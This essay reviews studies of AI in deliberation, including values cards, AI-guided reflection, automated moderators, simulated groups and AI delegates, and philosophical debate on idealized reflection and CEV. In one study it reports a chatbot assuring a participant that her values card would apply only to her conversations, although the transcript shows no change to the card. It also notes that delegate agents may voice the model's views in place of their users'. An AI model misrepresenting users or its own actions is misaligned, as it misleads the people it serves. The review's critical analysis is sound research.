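Klingefjord and colleagues think that people who repeat a slogan can often say something more personal if someone asks the right questions. In their method, moral graph elicitation, a chatbot asks those questions. They tried it on 500 Americans, recruited online to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In these, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old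 do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. Participants then told a chatbot built on GPT-4 what ChatGPT ought to consider in its reply.

The chatbot asks about choices the participant has made, or about someone they admire, and what that person paid attention to when choosing. It turns the answers into a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to look for. The card Igniting Curiosity, for instance, lists signs of genuine curiosity and chances to guide someone towards their passions. A card is more precise than a single word such as "honesty". Two people who both value honesty may have different cards, because one looks for gaps in the evidence for a claim and the other looks for signs that she is being true to herself.

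Participants then read a story, written by GPT-4, about an imaginary person who moves from the value on one card to the value on another, and say whether that person became wiser. The new value counts as wiser if it clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one. In one story, someone who wanted to instil discipline realises that the aim was always a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to get there. If a majority agrees that the change was wise, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second. The cards and arrows form the moral graph, and each arrow applies to a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.

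The researchers find the winning values with PageRank, a method first developed for ranking web pages. A card scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring cards, so a value can win even if few people named it at first. The card Informed Autonomy came up most often among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

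The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. When the researchers showed participants where their own value had ended up, 89 per cent thought its position was fair. The researchers also report convergence across the political spectrum on contentious topics such as abortion.

### Whether the method finds agreement or creates it

That last claim is hard to assess because the main text does not break the results down by party, and an arrow requires only a majority. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 75 per cent of the Democrats but only 35 per cent of the Republicans think a change was wise. The total is 55 per cent, so the graph includes the arrow but does not show the split between the parties.

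The method also removes many disagreements before participants compare anything. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that the process does not count ideological slogans as values, and that it assigns competing values to different contexts where it can. If two values still conflict, it looks for a third that balances them, and it leaves out the conflict if that fails, which happens about 4 per cent of the time. These steps are sensible when writing a guide for a chatbot, but they make the finished graph poor evidence of how much people agree.

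One published interview shows how a chatbot can miss part of what a participant means. The participant began by saying that life is sacred to God and that abortion is murder. Asked about her own life, she described a time when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and said that her faith had since matured. The chatbot gave her a card called Religious Adherence, which tells ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected twice, because she did not want it to encourage Muslims or Buddhists in religions she considered false. The chatbot assured her that the card would apply only to its conversations with her. She accepted it "only with fellow Christians", but the transcript shows no change to the card. Participants judged another value, Faith-anchored Personal Growth, wiser than hers. That value emphasises a person's own relationship with their faith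 and their own conscience.

Her card omits her belief that life is sacred, which is a value by any ordinary definition, and her belief that only one religion is true. The chatbot's assurance is also hard to reconcile with the graph's purpose of guiding a model that many people use.

The question also made agreement easier. Participants considered how a chatbot should advise a girl about abortion, rather than whether abortion is wrong. As with the French law on assisted dying, people can agree that she should be free to think it through and still disagree about what she should do.

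The comparisons may have a similar effect. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the software chose pairs of values that could be better and worse versions of the same concern. It avoided pairs such as curiosity and a healthy family life, where moving from one to the other would mean deciding that a different concern matters more. People's values are most likely to conflict over pairs like these.

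A fairly simple experiment could test how much the stories matter. Half the participants would read the story about discipline and curiosity in reverse, so that a lover of curiosity learns that nobody achieves much without discipline. If majorities approved of the change in both directions, the storytelling would explain much of the agreement. The small number of cycles doesn't rule this out, because a model that usually writes its stories in the same direction would produce few cycles anyway. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the graph and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

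The 89 per cent agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. The study's appendix describes them as endorsing the winning value ahead of their own, but someone can think their value lost fairly and still prefer it. Nobody rated the values before and after the process, so the study cannot show that people's values moved closer together. It does offer some evidence that slogans hide common ground, because people whose first answers sounded most ideological were just as likely as others to say that the process had captured what they cared about.

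When they published these results, the researchers were training a model on a larger graph and did not yet know whether users would prefer it. They also said the method might work less well in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China.

### Reflection before a group discussion

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) also used a chatbot to question people, but they randomly assigned participants to conditions and measured their opinions several times. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three. Each group considered one policy: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some people to work in order to keep Medicaid (public health insurance), or letting the police use live facial recognition.

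Everyone read a neutral briefing and rated the policy from 1 to 7. For the next seven minutes, some participants watched an unrelated video and others wrote down their thoughts. The rest talked to a chatbot told to stay neutral. It helped them explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it by text message for ten minutes with two people from the same condition, and gave a final rating.

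| | Video | Written reflection | Reflection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 131 | 132 | 128 |
| People who changed their rating before the discussion | 17.4% | 23.0% | 30.1% |
| Average movement before the discussion, in either direction | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Average movement over the whole session, in either direction | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Change in spread within groups during the discussion | −0.37 | −0.45 | −0.56 |

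The spread is the distance between a group's two most extreme members, so a group with ratings of 2, 4 and 6 has a spread of 4. It narrowed in all three conditions, so policy opinions converged. Li and colleagues suggest that reflecting with the AI prepared people to reach a deeper consensus. Their evidence is weak because they test whether the spread narrowed within each condition but report no test of the differences between conditions. The result for the video groups implies a standard error of about 0.14. If the standard error for the AI groups is similar, the difference of 0.19 between the video and AI groups could easily be due to chance.

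Li and colleagues measured the narrowing from the second rating, which participants gave after the reflection. Written reflection had made people's positions slightly more extreme than the video had, so some of the later narrowing in the written-reflection groups may only have reversed this.

The AI had a clearer effect on how people talked. A language model scored the messages for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments, and about 62 per cent of the AI groups scored above the typical video group. The improvement came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. Because the same model had guided the reflection, its scores might have favoured the AI groups, but checks with another model and with human readers gave similar scores.

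The AI that questioned participants is unlikely to have pushed them strongly towards one policy. Such a push would probably have left its users with different views from people who had watched a video, but the direction of change did not differ between the three conditions. Over the whole session, participants moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and against the Medicaid requirement, and hardly moved on broadcasting.

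The AI could still have steered people in subtler ways. By the end, everyone had also taken part in a discussion. The AI's users changed their minds more before the discussion, and other participants changed theirs more during it. If the AI nudged people towards the view their group would have reached anyway, the final results would look the same.

The average would also not reveal whether an AI had pushed people towards the middle. If the AI moved equal numbers of supporters down 0.3 points and opponents up 0.3 points, it would create convergence by itself, but the average would stay the same. A measure of how extreme people's positions were after reflection could detect this, but the only difference Li and colleagues describe on that measure is between writing and the video. They accept that even a carefully neutral AI might influence people in ways their experiment did not detect. They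 also tested only three policies and took the final ratings straight after the discussion, so the experiment provides little evidence about lasting opinions and no direct evidence about values.

### An automated moderator

Software can also run the discussion itself. On the platform that Fishkin's laboratory uses, about ten people meet by video. The software limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts quiet members to speak and intervenes when someone uses uncivil language. The group makes some decisions itself, such as whether it has covered the arguments for and against a proposal.

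The main test was the second edition of America in One Room, on climate and energy, in September 2021. It had 962 participants and a control group of 661. The organisers counted 27 proposals as extremely polarized, using a looser version of the test they had used in Dallas. Opinion on 22 of them changed significantly compared with the control group. On many issues, Republican support for action on climate change rose from about 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more. Democrats became more willing to include new nuclear plants in the country's energy supply.

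These results resemble those from Dallas, and participants rated the platform at least as highly as people at other events had rated human moderators. But the two events had different participants and topics, and nobody randomly assigned people to a human or an automated moderator. The comparison therefore shows that an automated moderator can achieve similar results, but not that it works as well as a person would. A direct comparison would be easy to run online.

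The climate event also offers some evidence of why people changed their views. Agreement with factual statements about climate change rose most among participants who were initially most opposed to climate policies, while worry about the environment rose more evenly across the political spectrum. Participants whose factual agreement or worry increased most also tended to change their policy views most. New factual beliefs could explain much of the change in policy views. Worry is harder to classify, because it depends both on what people expect to happen and on how much they would mind.

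A year later, the organisers asked participants and controls which party should control Congress. Among people who thought climate was important to their vote, participants were more likely than controls to want a Democratic majority. Among those who gave it no importance, participants were 23 per cent less likely to want one. As in Dallas, deliberation seems to have made people's votes reflect their opinions more closely.

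### Replacing the participants

Software could supply the participants in a discussion as well as moderate it, which would let researchers run thousands of discussions overnight. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, checked whether simulated groups end up agreeing as often as the real groups they copy.

The real groups had discussed a logic puzzle called the Wason task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. For example, four cards might show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule might be that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose A and 4, but the answer is A and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule.

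Shao created an AI agent for each member of 100 groups and gave it that member's pre-discussion answer. The agents then talked, using a DeepSeek model in either its ordinary chat mode or its reasoning mode. The reworded puzzle used neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern" instead of letters and numbers, so that the model could not rely on remembering the famous answer.

| | Humans | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
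|---|---|---|---|
| All members gave the same answer (45 groups in which every human spoke) | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| All gave the same answer, reworded puzzle | not tested | 80.0% | 98.7% |
| All gave the same wrong answer, reworded puzzle | not tested | 43.3% | 74.0% |
| All gave the same answer when agents could not see each other's messages | not tested | 31.0% | 91.0% |

The first row leaves out groups with silent members because about a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, while the agents almost always did. Counting a silent member's last known answer brings the human figure down to 24 per cent. Shao chose the 45 groups after seeing the results, which is a weakness, but the gap was almost the same in a different comparison covering 98 groups.

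The agents may agree so much partly because they all run on one model. In reasoning mode, 91 per cent of groups reached the same answer even when the agents could not read one another's messages (last row). The agents resemble one person answering several times more than several people persuading each other. Many also abandoned the answers they were supposed to represent, and only 17 per cent of the reasoning agents kept theirs throughout. Agents running on a different developer's model also agreed too often, but by a smaller margin.

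Shao could identify the false agreement because the puzzle has a right answer and the original groups had left a record. Questions about values have no such answer, so if every agent drifted towards the idea of fairness built into the model, the result would look just like people coming to share a value.

Researchers also cannot correct the simulated agreement by subtracting a fixed amount. In an extra test with five groups and 20 people, Shao replayed a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents held on to their assigned opinions more firmly than the students had, and agreed too little. With so small a sample, the result is only suggestive, but it is more relevant to values than the puzzle, where the agents agreed too much.

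Predicting how real people would vote on a proposal raises similar problems. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), 44 students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. A language model used interviews with 90 people to predict how far each would support a draft, and the students tried to raise the total. The predictions matched 82 per cent of the positions those people had given on two original proposals, which is good but leaves about 16 of the 90 wrong. A draft with 55 predicted supporters could therefore have as few as 39 if every error overstated support. Students who keep rewriting to raise the predicted total will also tend to produce drafts whose support the model overestimates. Ravi and colleagues designed the tool for teaching, where such errors matter less than they would in government.

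### AI delegates

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents join discussions on behalf of real people. Each agent interviews its user and stores notes on their views. At set intervals, it looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the proposed group statements, and can add a statement of its own. The Schulze method then picks the winning statement, as in the Habermas Machine. Users can correct anything their agent has done, and they get a weekly email request to check one of its actions.

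Opinions that agents wrote by themselves were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic, averaging 0.745 compared with 0.649 on a similarity measure where 1 means no difference. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues think the opinions may reflect the model's own view of a topic instead of the user's. However, only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who make time for one may have more distinctive views anyway.

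The winning statements were also rather vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement and had two other language models judge the results. Habermolt's own method produced the statements that best fitted the agents' views, but they scored only about 2 out of 5 for giving a policymaker something specific to act on. A model told to be specific scored higher on that measure, but one of the two judges rated its statements as fitting the agents' views much less well. Users did not rate any of the statements in this comparison.

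Users could object when an agent misrepresents them, but of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have checked. The software also places each new statement in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until the agent assesses it, so an agent can affect the result before it has assessed all the options.

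Low and colleagues point out that deliberation is supposed to change the people who take part. On Habermolt, agents do most of the deliberating in their users' absence. A user who reads the winning statement might be persuaded by it, but the site cannot distinguish this from a change of mind for some other reason. The agents may therefore reach a consensus while the people they represent remain as divided as before.

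## Extrapolating from a weekend of discussion to idealized reflection

The case for extrapolating from deliberation experiments is that a Deliberative Poll gives people a little of the information, time and exposure to other views that idealized reflection would give them in full. If a little deliberation brings opposed groups closer, more should bring them closer still. The direction people move in over a weekend would then hint at where they would end up after idealized reflection.

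### Different curves through the same weekend

In America in One Room, the gap between the parties on whether undocumented immigrants must return home before applying to come back legally fell 38 per cent, from 4.67 points to 2.88. If every further weekend removed 38 per cent of the remaining gap, the parties would be about 0.4 points apart after five weekends in total.

But part of the gap may come from mistakes that discussion corrects, and the rest from a difference in values that it leaves alone. The gap would then shrink towards a floor. If the floor is *L*, and each weekend multiplies the distance above it by *r*, the gap after *n* weekends is

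*L + (4.67 − L) × rⁿ*

| Floor | After one weekend | After two | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.88 | 1.78 | 1.10 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 2.88 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| 2.5 | 2.88 | 2.57 | 2.51 | 2.50 |

The formula has two unknowns, and data from a single weekend cannot determine both. Any floor from 0 to just under 2.88 fits the Dallas figures exactly. A second weekend would have narrowed this range, but Fishkin and colleagues asked about policy only once more, ten months later, with no further deliberation in between.

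The forecast also depends on which proposal is chosen. On the Green New Deal, the gap between the parties grew from 4.59 to 4.98 points. If it kept growing by the same proportion each weekend, it would reach 10.4 points after ten weekends, which is impossible on a 10-point scale. The forecast of near-agreement on immigration uses the same method.

Reversion makes the curves even harder to tell apart. Ten months after Dallas, only about 28 per cent of the shift in participants' average score on immigration remained. Suppose the party gap behaves similarly, so that each weekend removes 38 per cent of the current gap, and 72 per cent of the total reduction since the start is then reversed before the next weekend. The gap would be 2.88 at the end of the first weekend and back up to 4.17 before the second. It would then be 2.57 at the end of the second weekend, 2.52 at the end of the third, and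 about 2.5 at the end of every later one.

These figures are almost the same as those in the bottom row of the table. A researcher who surveyed people only at the end of each weekend would wrongly conclude that no discussion could remove the remaining disagreement. Each weekend would be as effective as the first, but everyday life between weekends would be undoing its effect. Also surveying people at the start of each weekend would reveal this.

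### What models of opinion change predict

Mathematical models of how people influence one another give some idea of which curve to expect. In the simplest, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including their own. If *xⱼ* is the opinion of person *j* and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight that person *i* gives it, the new opinion of person *i* is

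*Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ*

where each person's weights add up to 1. Suppose Anna rates the electric buses at 8 out of 10 and Ben rates them at 2. If each gives a weight of 0.8 to their own view and 0.2 to the other's, they move to 6.8 and 3.2, and the gap falls from 6 points to 3.6. It then falls to 2.16 and goes on shrinking by 40 per cent a round until both are at 5. A larger group will also reach consensus if everyone gives some weight to their own view and everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through other people.

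Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an attachment to initial views in 1990. In their model, each person's new opinion is

*s × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − s) × (own initial opinion)*

where *s* is how open the person is to influence. Suppose Anna and Ben each have an *s* of 0.5 and, when averaging, give 0.6 to their own view and 0.4 to the other's. They again move to 6.8 and 3.2 in the first round, exactly as before. But in the second round the gap shrinks only to 3.36, and it never falls below 3.33, because each of them is still partly tied to where they began.

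In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's 2002 model of bounded confidence, people average only the opinions close enough to their own to take seriously. If six people start at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and each listens only to those no more than 2 points away, everyone seems to be coming together at first. After four rounds the two people in the middle have moved from 4 and 6 to 4.2 and 5.8, and an observer who left then would expect agreement. But the others on their own sides then pull them apart, and the group ends as two clusters that no longer listen to each other, with three people at 3.3 and three at 6.7.

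Both Friedkin and Johnsen's model and DeGroot's can explain why participants went back towards their initial views after Dallas. Some 500 participants went home to friends and relatives who had not deliberated, and in DeGroot's model, averaging with them would pull the participants back even if they had no special attachment to their old opinions. Bounded confidence may describe ordinary political life better than it describes a Deliberative Poll, where moderators make sure that people hear views far from their own.

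None of these models explains everything people do in groups. Averaging can never take anyone beyond the most extreme opinion in the group, and it can explain why like-minded groups in Colorado moved past their original average only if the more extreme members had more influence. It also doesn't easily explain why the savings bond in Dallas lost support in both parties. If each party had simply given some weight to the other's average, Republican support would have risen towards the Democrats' level. The participants seem to have responded to arguments about the bond as well as to one another's opinions.

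Models in which people average their opinions are seriously limited as a guide to idealized reflection, which is supposed to change minds through reasons. Two people who average their opinions will eventually agree even if both are wrong and neither has learned anything. The models are still useful as a warning, because they show that the same initial shift in opinion can lead to consensus, lasting disagreement or separate camps.

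### Whether full information is more of the same

Even a perfect forecast of people's views after fifty weekends of discussion might not be much evidence about idealized reflection. A briefing document gives people a few dozen facts, whereas full information would include every fact that bears on the choice. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that anything like an ordinary person could take in all of those facts. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This being says the patterns are something like happiness but cannot explain their appeal in terms Carlsmith would understand. Carlsmith could instead choose a world of happy puppies, which he already knows to be good. He asks whether his enlarged self has seen something precious or has just become an alien.

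Participants in a Deliberative Poll can usually explain why they changed their minds in terms their earlier selves could have understood, which gives some reason to trust the change. This check is no longer available when reflection is extremely idealized, so a weekend of discussion may not be a smaller version of the same process.

Carlsmith also draws on the idea, associated with David Hume, that facts alone cannot settle what people should want for its own sake. If that is right, people who disagree about ultimate ends would still face the same choice with perfect information, and learning more could not reduce their disagreement below a certain level.

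Philosophers have examined a closely related idea for decades. "Ideal Advisor" accounts, as Rosati (1995) calls them, hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want her to pursue. They appeal to what the advisor would want for her, rather than for itself, because the two have different needs. For example, someone going to the cinema should look up when the film starts, but her fully informed self would already know.

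In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that this approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong article by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author, sets out four of his objections. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many possible advisors who may disagree, such as idealized versions of herself at 20 and at 60. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for trading one off against another.

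Two more objections concern how anyone could become fully informed about different lives. Sobel thinks that people can judge some lives only by living them, but that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. A devout nun and a hard-drinking poet might each be unable to judge the other's life fairly. The advisor would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that remembering a life from a different point of view may be nothing like living it, and that the process might drive the advisor mad. Finally, he objects that an advisor used to near-perfection might find the ordinary person's life so limited that it would advise her to die.

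Sobel's deeper worry, which Murphy (1999) quotes, is that people value things as they do partly because of the limits that idealization removes. A parent's love for a particular child may depend partly on not having lived a thousand other lives with other children. If so, removing those limits could change what the person values instead of revealing it.

Rosati asks why anyone should obey such an advisor. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. She also objects that these accounts identify people with their current motivations, although their ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are among a person's motivations, so an account based on those motivations can include them.

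When participants go home and change their minds back, there is a similar question about which opinion has more authority. They were better informed on the last day, which is a reason to favour the opinion they held then, but that reason is not decisive if a participant later thinks she got carried away.

### The order of arguments and the choice of company

Idealized reflection could also lead the same person to different conclusions, depending on the order in which they hear arguments. Suppose someone starts at 5 on a 10-point scale and hears two arguments, one pointing to 10 and the other to 0. If she moves halfway towards each as she hears it, hearing the argument for 10 first takes her to 7.5 and then 3.75. The opposite order takes her to 2.5 and then 6.25, on the other side of the midpoint. If she instead gave her starting view and both arguments equal weight, she would finish at 5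 in either order.

A defender of idealized reflection can say that sound reasoning weighs arguments in a way that doesn't depend on their order. This works if the reasoner stays the same throughout, but Carlsmith gives examples in which an experience changes the person doing the weighing. One is a novel that contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this before opening the book may see it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would think that she had learned something. Another is a machine that produces such bliss that its users come to regard using it as the highest good. The outcome of idealized reflection may depend on whether full information includes the novel or the machine, and at what stage.

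The people someone meets can also affect the values they reach through reflection. In Carlsmith's everyday example, a man meets a woman who loves the Stoic philosophers and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to another state with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends, and his values change as a result. If he had met someone else, he might have reflected just as carefully and ended up with different values.

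The deliberation experiments offer only indirect evidence about what people would value after idealized reflection. In New Haven, the groups that discussed revenue sharing first finished with almost the same average opinion as those that discussed it second. This mildly supports the hope that order does not matter, but the researchers varied the order of two unrelated topics, not of arguments about one. The Colorado experiment is less encouraging, since people from the two cities moved further apart when they talked only with others from their own city.

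Carlsmith also finds problems with letting people choose their own method of reflection. They may be unsure which method they want, or choose one that leaves them permanently mistaken. Asking which method they would choose after reflection only raises the question of how they should reflect on that choice. Their approval of the method afterwards is not enough either, because a method that brainwashed them could also make them grateful for it. By the same reasoning, participants' high opinion of a Deliberative Poll is weak evidence that it improved their judgement.

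### How defenders of idealized reflection reply

The objections are most damaging to anyone who uses idealization to define what is good for a person, because such a definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. crazy88 and the co-author point out that Yudkowsky instead proposed extrapolation as a way for an AI to find out what people value, and that such a method can be useful without being perfect. A slightly inaccurate thermometer can still show that a patient has a fever.

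They also suggest replacing the single advisor with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and let them vote and make trades. This gives the disagreeing advisors a way to settle their differences, and nobody has to live every life and then forget it. But the members might still look down on ordinary lives. If most possible lives would drive a person mad, choosing members at random could also produce "a vote by the mad". One reader of the article asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when few people think it settles conflicts of value between people.

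Another reader answered the objection about wanting to die by arguing that an advisor who had enjoyed a perfect life might see an ordinary one as a terrible loss only if it judged lives by how far they fell short of its own. People do tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses this way, but doing so makes their preferences inconsistent, so a good process of idealization would correct it. The reader also denied that idealized people must share the feelings of every self they might become. A person addicted to heroin would want more of it, but knowing this gives someone who is not addicted no reason to start.

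A further reply is that idealized reflection need not produce agreement about everything. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests, for example, that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while disagreeing about the best pizza toppings. Despite his doubts, Carlsmith thinks that almost none of his plausible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats. Even if reflection can lead to many different conclusions, there may be some it never leads to. This fits Yudkowsky's wish to require less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about.

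Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, adds that people can get what they want without agreeing if there are enough resources. Two people who each want an apple have no conflict when there are two apples. Abundance helps with disagreements about who gets what, but it helps less with disagreements about what other people may do. Someone who thinks nobody should have assisted dying will not be satisfied by being free to refuse it.

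These replies make idealized reflection easier to defend but weaken the case for extrapolating to it from a weekend in Dallas. If reflective people would agree mainly on ruling out terrible outcomes, most of that agreement probably exists already. Deliberative Polls rarely ask about such outcomes, because organisers choose subjects that divide the public.

### Doing without convergence

Some writers think that looking for convergence is a mistake. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the picture of society as a group with a deep shared objective, in which all disagreement comes from misunderstanding. The paper associates this picture with both Yudkowsky and the Habermas Machine. It argues that people want different things, and no argument will change that, but they can live together because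 they share ways of resolving conflict.

The central idea in Leibo and colleagues' work is appropriateness, meaning the standards for how people dress, speak and behave, which vary with the setting and are often arbitrary. Friends may take turns paying for dinner, while strangers follow norms that other people enforce through approval and disapproval. A comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service chatbot should likewise behave differently, and designing them doesn't require a theory of what everyone ultimately values. Leibo and colleagues worry that aiming for shared values could lead one group to impose its own on others.

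Leibo and colleagues' account fits some of the evidence better than the hope of convergence does. In the French convention on the end of life, many opponents of assisted dying approved the final report without adopting the majority's values. In Omagh, parents came to trust the other community more but remained Catholics or Protestants. But Leibo and colleagues are somewhat unfair to their opponents, since Yudkowsky did not assume that everyone would agree. They also acknowledge that shared standards can keep bad behaviour in place. A community may be peaceful because everyone knows that women are not supposed to speak, and some idea of what its members would think on reflection helps explain what is wrong with that.

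In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing but would leave communities and individual users to decide what that means. They favour design principles that promote disagreement and spread oversight among many institutions. If the results of reflection depend on whom people reflect with and the order in which they consider things, this approach has the advantage of not committing everyone to a single path.

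Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that human preferences should not be the target even if they converge, because coherent and widely shared preferences can still ruin a society. They want AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to adapt to different values only inside those limits. Yet they defend the limits as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. This is a claim about where reflection leads, and deliberation experiments could test it.

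Konya and colleagues would use deliberation to estimate a collective will, but they do not need people to converge either. They start from Thomas Hobbes's description of the will as the last desire or aversion before a person acts, and they represent everyone's considered judgements at a given time as a matrix with a row for each person. They decided against limiting the matrix to judgements that are coherent or that come from collective deliberation.

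This makes their task more manageable than Yudkowsky's, because they need to find out what people think after deliberating rather than where endless reflection would take them. A Deliberative Poll can estimate this for the policies it covers. But their definition refers to people's will at a particular time, and the Dallas results show how much the timing matters. An AI that acted on participants' views from the last day would have followed a different immigration policy from one that acted on their views the next July.

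### A study that would tell more

A better study would first repeat the deliberation, perhaps by having the same people meet for six weekends over a year and surveying them at the start and end of each. The surveys at the start would show how far people's answers had drifted back since the previous meeting. With 200 people from each party and a standard deviation of 3 points in their answers, the standard error of the party gap would be about 0.3. A second weekend could then probably distinguish a floor of 2.5 from no floor, since the predicted gaps differ by 0.8. Distinguishing a floor of 1.5 from no floor would take about six times as many people, and more still after allowing for group members' influence on one another, so extra rounds would probably cost less than a larger sample.

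The researchers would also randomly assign people to mixed groups, like-minded groups, or a control group that only answered the surveys. They would randomize which team wrote each discussion group's briefing materials and the order in which the group heard the arguments. Halfway through, they could merge some like-minded groups with groups from the other side. If the members ended up with the same views as the mixed groups, the group they started in would have had little lasting effect. Running the study in several countries would show whether people with different histories move toward the same views.

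One way to measure values separately from beliefs is to fix the facts and find the point at which a person switches sides. In the electric bus example, the researchers could tell Ben to assume a cost of 0.2 and ask how large the environmental benefit would have to be before he supported the buses. Because he gives cost three times as much weight as the environment, he should switch at 0.6, while Anna should switch at about 0.07. If Ben's switching point later fell to 0.4, he would be giving cost only twice as much weight. If he accepted the assumed figures, new beliefs about buses could not explain the change. The researchers could then check whether he had also changed his answers about a factory or a nature reserve that no one had discussed.

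| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Switching points keep moving closer, along every path | Reflection brings these people's values together, at least this far |
| Factual beliefs converge but switching points do not | Disagreement has a floor, set by differences in values |
| People on different paths end up in different places, even after merging | The outcome depends on order and company |
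| Views converge each weekend and separate again at home | Surroundings are undoing the effect of deliberation |

Follow-up surveys after one year and five years would show which changes in opinion lasted. Researchers should also use them to ask participants which of their opinions they stand by. They could show participants the opinions and reasons they gave at the end of the last weekend, and ask those who had since changed their minds whether they had found a better argument or simply drifted back. Because people may approve of whatever has changed them, researchers should also ask participants at the start which kinds of influence they would distrust.

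Such a study would be expensive, although automated moderators would lower the cost, and the people who stayed for all six weekends would be even less typical than those who attend one. If groups with the same information kept reaching different conclusions, it would be hard to keep assuming that reflection leads everyone to the same values, though a defender could still hope that more time would bring the groups together. Even if all the groups agreed, they might later diverge over questions they had not reached in six weekends.
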